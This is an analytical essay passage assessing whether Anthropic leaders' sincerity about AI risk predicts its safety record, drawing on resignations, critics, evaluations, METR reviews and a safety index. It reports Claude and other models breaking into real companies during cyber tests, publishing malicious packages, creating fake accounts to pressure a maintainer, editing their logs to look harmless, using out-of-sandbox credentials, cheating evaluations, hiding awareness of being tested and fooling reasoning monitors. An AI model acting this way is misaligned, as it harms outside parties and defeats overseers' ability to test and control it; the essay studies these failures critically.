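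One way to check is to see how Anthropic responds when OpenAI does something generous. Zarkesh called OpenAI's publication of its models' perplexity a "true olive branch", because labs guard these figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh worried that Anthropic would find it hard to extend the same trust, because there would be reasonable arguments against almost any way of pacing AI, and the company might struggle to separate those arguments from its competitive interests.

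Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December, just over a week after the letter appeared, and offered to collaborate. That counts against Zarkesh's worry. Kaplan warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Zarkesh had predicted this type of objection, but it is a good one, and Zarkesh had made a similar point. Zarkesh also acknowledges that OpenAI may prefer this measure because OpenAI would do well under it. A more informative test would be whether Anthropic would accept a measure that put it at a disadvantage.

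Concern about AI is also common at other labs. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta, signed the July letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Zarkesh concludes that Anthropic's overall effect on the world is hard to justify. The company has pushed the frontier forward itself, and its models have helped Chinese developers through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Zarkesh also believes that Anthropic has pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and that its hostility towards competitors and China has made cooperation harder.

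This part of the letter has the least evidence behind it. Somebody who ran research infrastructure would know how fast Anthropic was moving, but not how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic. Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations after leaving, many with people at other labs, who may find it convenient to blame Anthropic for the race.

### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed with him

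Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In posts announcing his resignation in September 2026, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. In his account, the company that understood the danger better was racing just as hard. This is unusually direct testimony that sincerity may change little, though it comes from one person who saw only part of each company.

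Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers often sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Soares, who posts as So8res, describes a possible example. In a television interview that September, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon almost immediately denied. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

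Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was blunter than Amodei. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he publicly said Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

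Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also replied to Coxon, speaking only for himself. According to Nolan, he wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and that researchers can so far only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. He said companies keep building anyway because they fear less responsible competitors and because they face commercial pressure. Coxon had mentioned only the first reason when explaining Anthropic's behaviour. If Marks is right about the second, companies still act partly from ordinary business motives even when the concern is sincere.

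Hubinger and Coxon agree that the danger is serious and that Anthropic's concern is real, yet Hubinger stayed and Coxon left the industry. Coxon thinks that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that no better option exists. Hubinger could accept that and still think his work makes a bad situation somewhat better. Whether he should stay also depends on who would replace him and what he could achieve elsewhere, and knowing that both men mean well does not help to answer that.

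### The case for working there

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, has replied to critics that he has written down limits and would quit if the company crossed them. Writing them down is a sensible precaution. The shuttle engineers accepted a little more damage after each flight, and a list made in advance would have shown them how far their standards had shifted. But outsiders can't check a private list, and its author has to decide whether the company has crossed a line. A company of 5,000 people can also easily absorb one resignation. If a few hundred researchers told the board what would make them leave, their limits would put much more pressure on the company.

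Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team that studied whether powerful AI would arrive soon, develop fast, have big effects and turn out badly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, put the chance that powerful AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and did not think Anthropic was immune to the pressures of a race. He had written about AI risk for years before he had any stake in the company, so his fear is hard to dismiss as marketing. His decision to join deserves more scrutiny, because he explained it publicly just as he was acquiring that stake. He also showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he spoke only for himself.

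Someone in Carlsmith's position could work at Anthropic without believing that it makes the world safer. He could think that the company will build Claude with or without him, and that Claude will be less dangerous if people like him help shape its character. This seems reasonable for one person. But if hundreds of people reason this way, together they supply much of the talent and reputation that keep Anthropic at the frontier, and the company might not be able to carry on without them.

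Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has sketched a more ambitious defence of a careful frontier company by comparing it to a scouting party sent ahead into a dangerous forest. People who fear the forest might still want to go in first, because scouts can find the dangers while the main group is still safe, and some dangers may be invisible from the edge.

Developing advanced AI to study its risks helps other developers only if the lab reports what it finds and the others wait for those findings before moving ahead. Anthropic reports a good deal through its safety research and risk assessments. But it also sells products that can speed up AI development, and Zarkesh believes that other labs began moving faster when they saw how far ahead Anthropic was. If so, everyone will reach the riskiest stage of AI development sooner, with less time to use what Anthropic has learned.

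### Holding the leaders to their own beliefs

Soares starts from what the company's leaders say they believe and asks whether the company acts accordingly. He argues that those beliefs oblige them to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that push labs to race. Evidence that the leaders are sincere can't rebut this argument, which already assumes they are, and can only make the gap between their beliefs and conduct harder to excuse.

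Probably no company could meet the standard of "everything in your power." It would be fairer to ask whether Anthropic's effort is in proportion to the danger its leaders describe. When Soares published his essay on 19 November, Amodei had called for a slower pace, but the company's leaked bill contained nothing about pacing. Eleven days later, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The proposal is a real attempt to change the situation, but whether it is enough depends partly on how hard Anthropic pushes for it in Congress and partly on whose estimate of the danger one uses. Someone who thinks the risk is "not all that high" has less reason than Hubinger to use the company's influence on it.

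Soares doesn't accept that the leaders are completely honest, and he calls Anthropic's communications "slimy". But his main argument would apply equally to leaders who never misled anyone.

CA23, an anonymous writer, says even less about motives, but infers Anthropic's plan from its behaviour and criticises that plan. The essay is useful partly because it begins with six points in Anthropic's defence. CA23 grants that lasting safety is very hard to achieve and that Anthropic has one of the few plans that anyone has fully laid out. CA23 also accepts that commercial success helps the company influence policy, that its models misbehave less in everyday ways than OpenAI's, and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Finally, CA23 allows that the strategy might be the best available if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible.

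The last of those concessions clarifies the dispute. If AI systems will reliably do what their developers intend, the main danger is that the wrong people will control them, and good people should hurry to build them first. If the systems might not, hurrying could be disastrous no matter who wins. Claude's better everyday behaviour is some evidence for the first view, but a model that behaves well in ordinary conversations might still act differently with far more power.

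The remaining point in CA23's defence is that people today aren't very moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gain power. Only this defence depends heavily on the leaders' character, since it fails unless they would use power better than whoever else might have it. Even then, they and their successors would need good judgement as well as good intentions.

### Belief as a business advantage

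Ben Thompson, who writes about technology companies, thinks sincere belief makes Anthropic a fiercer competitor. In April 2026, Anthropic said Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. Two months later it released Fable, a version with safeguards. Users apparently found a way around the safeguards, and the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos for every customer to comply, but argued that the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) asked why a company that thought Mythos so dangerous would release Fable at all, and then fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want.

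Thompson argues that Anthropic has a strong commercial need to release its models, because rivals soon copy them and sell something similar for less. Because Anthropic believes in its own commitment to safety, he says, it can act on that need without embarrassment. In a passage that Molly White's website reproduces under *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, he writes that the company's safety arguments work because, to Anthropic, "they aren't justifications". He contrasts this with OpenAI, which he thinks lost its lead partly because of internal conflict after ChatGPT came out.

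Thompson's theory explains Anthropic's commercial decisions a little too easily, since almost any of them could be described as excused by an appeal to safety. It doesn't explain why Anthropic held Mythos back for months, or why it gave up government business over how the military could use Claude. The company could also have sincerely believed that Mythos was dangerous in general and that this particular bypass was trivial. Thompson is more persuasive about unity. If staff who believe in a mission argue less and work harder, sincerity could make Anthropic better at building powerful AI, which would also increase any harm the company does by speeding up the race.

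Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic about three years ago, also thinks the company's belief in its own goodness helps it gain power. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), he accepts that the company has made serious sacrifices and that many people there wholeheartedly want to do good. But he doubts that any large organisation can aim at something as complicated as the good. Thousands of people can coordinate only on a simple story, he argues, and Anthropic's is that its staff are the good guys. He concludes that the company seeks power in whatever ways are compatible with that story. While he was there, he says, the policy team explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser, which would give it great influence over national strategy.

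If Vendrov is right, Anthropic should be more willing to make visible sacrifices than equally useful ones that go unnoticed. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they mostly hear about the visible ones. Embedded evaluators might do better, because they could see which dull precautions the company pays for. But Vendrov also says that the staff want to look good to themselves and each other, so even a secret sacrifice wouldn't refute his theory. The theory is more useful as a warning about how to interpret Anthropic's record than as a prediction of what the company will do.

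### A statement with many kinds of signatory

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, of using safety as a brand to attract investors and staff, and of lobbying for rules that favour it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a rare coalition. They include Nobel laureates, mathematicians, philosophers, people who want to halt AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate it.

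The statement doesn't make clear whether the leaders are sincere. The phrase about branding suggests cynicism, but Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warning about "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A company that has convinced itself of this isn't lying when it says so. Both descriptions could be true of different people at Anthropic, or of the same people at different times.

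The list is impressive for its length and variety, but the variety also makes it hard to interpret. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might sign because Anthropic is going too fast, while an accelerationist might sign because it supports regulation that would hurt smaller companies. They can't both be right about what Anthropic should do differently. Most signatories have also never worked there, so a hundred signatures aren't a hundred independent observations of the company. The charge about lobbying needs care because Amodei says, as Mowshowitz records, that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. The leaked federal draft gives the critics a better example.

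Unlike most of the critics here, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, disputes the sincerity itself. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The testimony of Coxon and Zarkesh makes this hard to believe, because both had the chance to see whether the concern for safety was real and left thinking it was. Khlaaf also complains that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from current AI, such as fraud and ordinary errors. Sincerity doesn't answer this complaint, because a leader can care deeply about the wrong danger.

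### How much to believe the witnesses

Insiders know most about their company's motives and culture. They hear what people say when no journalist is present, and they see which arguments win in meetings and whether anyone gets into trouble for delaying a launch. They know much less about what a rival would have done if their company had held back. Coxon and Zarkesh are therefore better witnesses to the concern inside Anthropic than to Anthropic's effect on the race.

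Support for a lab's strategy among its staff also partly reflects who chose to work there. Suppose 1,000 qualified people consider joining Anthropic, and half of them think its strategy makes the world safer. If 40% of those supporters join but only 5% of the doubters do, the company hires 200 supporters and 25 doubters. About 89% of its staff then support the strategy, although the original 1,000 were evenly split. Later resignations would raise that figure, because the doubters are more likely to leave. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic. Staff may stay because they have looked closely and approve, but their shares, their friends and their sense of doing good also give them reasons to stay.

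Former employees have the opposite bias, since someone who has given up a career and perhaps a fortune would like to think it was necessary. So praise from people who left and criticism from people who stayed are usually the most informative. Zarkesh and Coxon left and had every reason to call their old colleagues frauds, but they didn't, which is good evidence that the concern is real. Hubinger, who stayed, said there was no convincing plan for aligning superintelligence, even though he had every reason to describe one.

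Hubinger's admission that the company lacks a plan deserves more weight than the warning about extinction, which might help sales. The admission has no such advantage, especially since it came shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. This is second-hand, and Adler doesn't name the researchers, but even if they are right, Anthropic isn't necessarily careless. Suppose Anthropic has a 60% chance of building the decisive system first and a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe if it does, while a rival has a 20% chance and a 30% risk. The overall chance of causing a catastrophe is then 9% for Anthropic and 6% for the rival. Anthropic's is higher because it is more likely to build the system first, even though the rival would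 run twice the risk.

### What the disagreement turns on

| Witness or critic | View of the motive | What the conclusion mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Zarkesh | Accepts it | How much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, and whether they deserve more trust |
| Coxon | Accepts it | Whether labs have a better option than racing |
| Hubinger | Accepts it | Whether safety work inside a lab can still succeed without a plan yet |
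| Carlsmith | Trusts it enough to join | Whether one person's work on Claude outweighs any help it gives the company |
| So8res | Takes the stated beliefs as a premise, but doubts the company's candour | What people with those beliefs ought to do |
| CA23 | Needs no view of it | How likely AI is to be misaligned, and how large Anthropic's lead will be |
| Thompson | Accepts it | Whether belief makes a company bolder in business |
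| Vendrov | Accepts it for many individuals, not for the organisation | Whether a large organisation can pursue the good |
| Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Divided or unstated | Different things for different signatories |
| Khlaaf | Disputes it | Whether present harms matter more than possible catastrophes |

Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to someone who believes the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* (2025) attributes to Anthropic's leaders the assumptions that superintelligence is probably not that hard to align and that misuse by totalitarian regimes is fairly likely and very bad. Those assumptions make it sensible for Anthropic to stay at the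 frontier.

The rest is mostly about rivals and the chances of an agreement. Suppose Anthropic faces a 20% overall risk of catastrophe if it keeps racing. If it holds back and pushes for an agreement instead, the risk is 5% if the agreement succeeds. If the agreement fails, a rival wins and the risk is 30%. Holding back is then safer only if an agreement has more than a 40% chance of success. But if the risk when a rival wins is 22% instead of 30%, a 12% chance is enough.

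So a low opinion of rivals makes racing look better in two ways. It raises the chance of success that an agreement would need to be worth pursuing, and it makes success seem less likely, because untrustworthy rivals might not keep their word. If Zarkesh is right that Anthropic has an incentive to hold that opinion, its leaders could turn down a worthwhile agreement while still caring about the outcome.

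A company can race and negotiate at the same time, as Amodei is trying to do, and CA23 grants that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over policy. Coxon thinks the Hugging Face attack made agreements between American labs more likely, but he doesn't think the world is on track to avoid a global race. He says preventing one might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models. Anthropic would learn more about its chances of avoiding a race from a promise by Chinese developers to accept outside inspection than from another resignation or another sacrifice of its own.

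## Direct measures of safety: tests, incidents and outside reviews

An AI model gets the same score on a test whether or not the people who trained it feared AI. Tests, accidents and outside reviews can therefore show things about a lab's safety that its leaders' motives can't. But most of this evidence reaches the public through the labs, which run many of the tests themselves and decide what outsiders may see.

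### Two Claude models, five months apart

Anthropic tests whether its models respect limits by running them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Help Net Security (2026) reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Mythos 5, from June, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

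The same people led Anthropic in June and November, presumably with the same motives, so their sincerity can't explain the difference between the two models. Knowing in June that Amodei cared about safety also wouldn't have helped anyone predict the 39% figure.

A fall from 39% to 3.1% is a very large improvement if it reflects how the models would behave in real use. The main reason to doubt this is that the newer model may have detected that it was being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

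Suppose the model also suspected a test in 96% of the scenarios in Anthropic's sandbox. If suspicion didn't affect its behaviour, its true rate of misbehaviour would be 3.1%. If it always behaved well when it suspected a test, all the misbehaviour would have come from the other 4% of scenarios, where the rate would be about 78%. The true rate is probably much nearer 3.1%, but the test result is consistent with both.

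To narrow the range, somebody would have to measure how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of this. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox with less of this awareness, which is slight evidence that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement. However, the two percentages come from a different set of tests than the sandbox results.

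Evaluators can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives earlier British results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to a model's internal workings. Only the lab can grant that access, so even a test of behaviour may depend on the lab's cooperation.

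A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is, since it might attack something it takes for a simulation but leave a real target alone. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer Claude models got better results because training had improved them or because they had become better at noticing tests. Incidents involving real systems avoid some of this difficulty, and several occurred in 2026.

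### How the models reached real systems

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face that later helped change Amodei's mind about pacing. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 test runs.

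The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

| Model | What it did | What happened when signs emerged that the target was real |
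|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and reached several hundred rows of its data | It recognised the system as real in all four runs and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems installed | It reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped |

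Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it first saw signs of trouble. It told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations four days later, and published its findings within a week of starting the search. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. A company that cared only about its reputation might have kept quiet, so the disclosure is reasonable evidence of care. But OpenAI had just admitted to something worse, so Anthropic risked unusually little damage to its reputation by disclosing when it did.

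The incidents reflect much less well on Anthropic's competence. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had checked that the exercises were cut off from the internet, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to notice that they weren't. The earliest of the three dated from April. After the company answered questions about the attacks, Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote back to Amodei that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar 2026).

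Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a warning, and its failure of competence was not using it. By Casar's account of OpenAI's report, an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody passed the warning upwards.

### The letter to Congress

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this view, Claude attacked real companies because it sincerely, and arguably reasonably, believed they were part of the exercise. Casar wrote on 10 August asking for logs and further details, and Anthropic replied on 24 August. Mowshowitz quotes the sentence Calvin later objected to, which blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals".

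A week after the reply, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a different explanation. The company now blamed its security and also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic explained the change in a longer assessment in September. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the original incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, although it made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same computer outputs one at a time, without the preceding events. The original model had apparently interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

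Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written about them. It said it made the mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which is believable. But its July post had already described how Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then dismissed that possibility partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

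In July, Anthropic was also cautiously hopeful because its newest model had stopped attacking once it identified its target as real. But when researchers reran the incident, the model kept attacking most of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Both mistakes favoured Anthropic, as self-serving judgement would predict, but two mistakes made in a hurry can't establish a habit. The company also did the work that exposed them and published the result. Its concern for safety probably helped to correct the error, but didn't stop Anthropic from giving Congress the wrong explanation.

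The September assessment also bears on whether Anthropic can judge risk before it releases a model. The company's pre-release audit had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. In a replica of such an exercise built afterwards, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

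Anthropic found that the filters on its public products, which were absent when these models ran, would have blocked the three main incidents. It also found no sign that Claude had goals of its own or that copies of it had worked together. But one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had concluded that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted its argument.

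### The same exercise with several labs' models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in July while testing models from more than one company. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The institute found no real-world harm.

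The UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as it usually did in such tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. Forkast reports 19 such actions across all seven models, in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, and the other six models together did so in one of 79, or about 1%.

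In the most direct comparison available between labs, the model from Anthropic, the lab best known for its sincerity, did far worse than the rest. The comparison is fair only if the models faced similar tasks, and it covers only one Anthropic model, which later ones have improved on. It still shows that a company's reputation for caring can be a very poor predictor of how a particular model behaves.

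Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident and found similar problems in models from companies other than Anthropic, although Mythos 5's were especially prominent. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated. Separately, The Decoder reported that every frontier model the institute tested had tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations.

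Anthropic wrote in September that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, but that statement covered only the incidents in the company's own tests. In the British test, according to Forkast, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless once the public began to question its code.

AISI is a government body that exists to study dangerous AI and has no product to sell, yet it let a model reach real people. This suggests that good motives are not enough to prevent such mistakes, since AISI should have been among the least likely to make one. It has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests and strengthened its monitoring.

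### What the companies changed

Both companies paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and which can teach it to cheat. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It also isolated the research model at the centre of its incident and, as Casar noted, held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

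Nolan (2026) compared new controls at OpenAI and Anthropic in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI's system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system scans each action as the model works and blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape. Anthropic also closed most outgoing internet connections from its computing clusters by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Nolan reports that those moves began in April, before the company knew about the incidents, which makes them better evidence of prior concern than the changes that followed public embarrassment.

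The two companies responded in very similar ways, although people credit them with very different motives. Steven Adler called the pauses "a good first step" but told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can check a lab's reasoning as well as its models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate.

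Part of the argument in Anthropic's report rested on a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The report also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but it agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence that had appeared by then, including its own tests.

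So Anthropic reached the right conclusion about the risk but argued for it badly. Someone who trusted the company because its leaders were sincere would also have been right about that model, but wouldn't have learned that the company's method might fail on a more dangerous one.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was less reassuring about the next report, which covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold is less useful when two groups with access to much of the same evidence can disagree about whether it has been crossed.

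The value of these reviews depends on what Anthropic shows METR and lets it publish. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out a lighter review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on considerably different terms.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control over the text |
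|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research | Anthropic's benchmark scores and answers, a staff interview, and ten working days with the model | It could review and edit the summary |
| 20 October | Misalignment | The risk report alone | It could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| 5 November | Automated research | A private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data | It could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

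*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. They also received company computers and desks, and Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Amodei had promised this arrangement for embedded evaluators in September.

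In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

A lab would want to keep such information from its rivals whether it sincerely thought faster rivals were dangerous or cynically feared losing customers to them, so the redactions are not evidence about Anthropic's motives. Because of the redactions, the public has to rely on METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence, much of which METR acknowledged could be read in several ways.

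Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disputes that METR deserves that reliance, arguing that it has too few staff, that its people are too close to the labs, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Gyges is right that such ties would be a concern in a financial auditor. Gyges is also right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, since it has already dropped one voluntary safety promise and could drop this one. But METR's closeness to the company hasn't stopped it from twice publishing findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed.

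METR has also tested whether Anthropic would notice an AI system misbehaving inside the company. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks there playing the part of such a system, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. All this would have been hard to learn from outside the company, or by asking whether Anthropic's leaders meant well.

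Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of the risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and he wishes it had. A review requested by the trustees would depend a little less on the goodwill of the people being reviewed.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a panel of experts grade the leading companies. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top scores on a scale where an A is worth 4, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives the grades.

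| Company | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Fourth place, with a passing grade |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Passing grades, behind Meta |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | F |

Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas. OpenAI beat it on risk assessment because it had a broader set of tests and its work with outside testers was more varied. The panel was hardly biased in Anthropic's favour, since it included Krueger, who later signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group where Calvin works. Their individual grades are confidential, but their presence on the panel makes Anthropic's first place stronger evidence than the same result from a panel of admirers.

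These scores give some support to the view that the lab with the most credible motives also behaves better. However, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is small, and no company scored above C− for existential safety, the area closest to what Anthropic's leaders say they fear most. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause.

The index mostly measures policies, disclosures and company conduct, and is much less informative about how models behave when nobody expects trouble. The reviewers' evidence ended on 3 June, before either company had disclosed its summer incidents. By then Claude had already broken into real organisations' systems during tests, but Anthropic didn't know, so the reviewers could not have marked the company down for it.

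### Why a longer list of failures can be a good sign

Anthropic's first search of its records missed a fourth attack, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's investigation, staff found the attack in a set that the search had overlooked. The investigation therefore led to the discovery before METR had examined the records itself. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

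In its August risk report, Anthropic also disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help protect against chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Amodei's list of costly decisions includes the biology safeguards, but they were incomplete during the gap.

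Counting all this against Anthropic might mislead a reader, because a lab that cares about safety has more reason to look for failures and publish them. Sincerity can therefore make its record look worse. Suppose one lab has 5 serious incidents in a year, finds 4 and publishes all 4, while another has 20, finds 5 and publishes 2. The first lab's public record looks twice as bad, although the second had four times as many incidents.

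A lab could use the same reasoning to excuse any record, since a careless lab also produces a long list of incidents. It helps to know how hard the lab searched. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is more informative than four incidents with no total given, although most of those transcripts came from work in which nothing like a cyberattack was likely. Running the same test on every lab's models is better still, because a lab then can't lower the count by searching less. The 43 British runs of Mythos 5 are therefore harder for Anthropic to explain away than its own disclosures.

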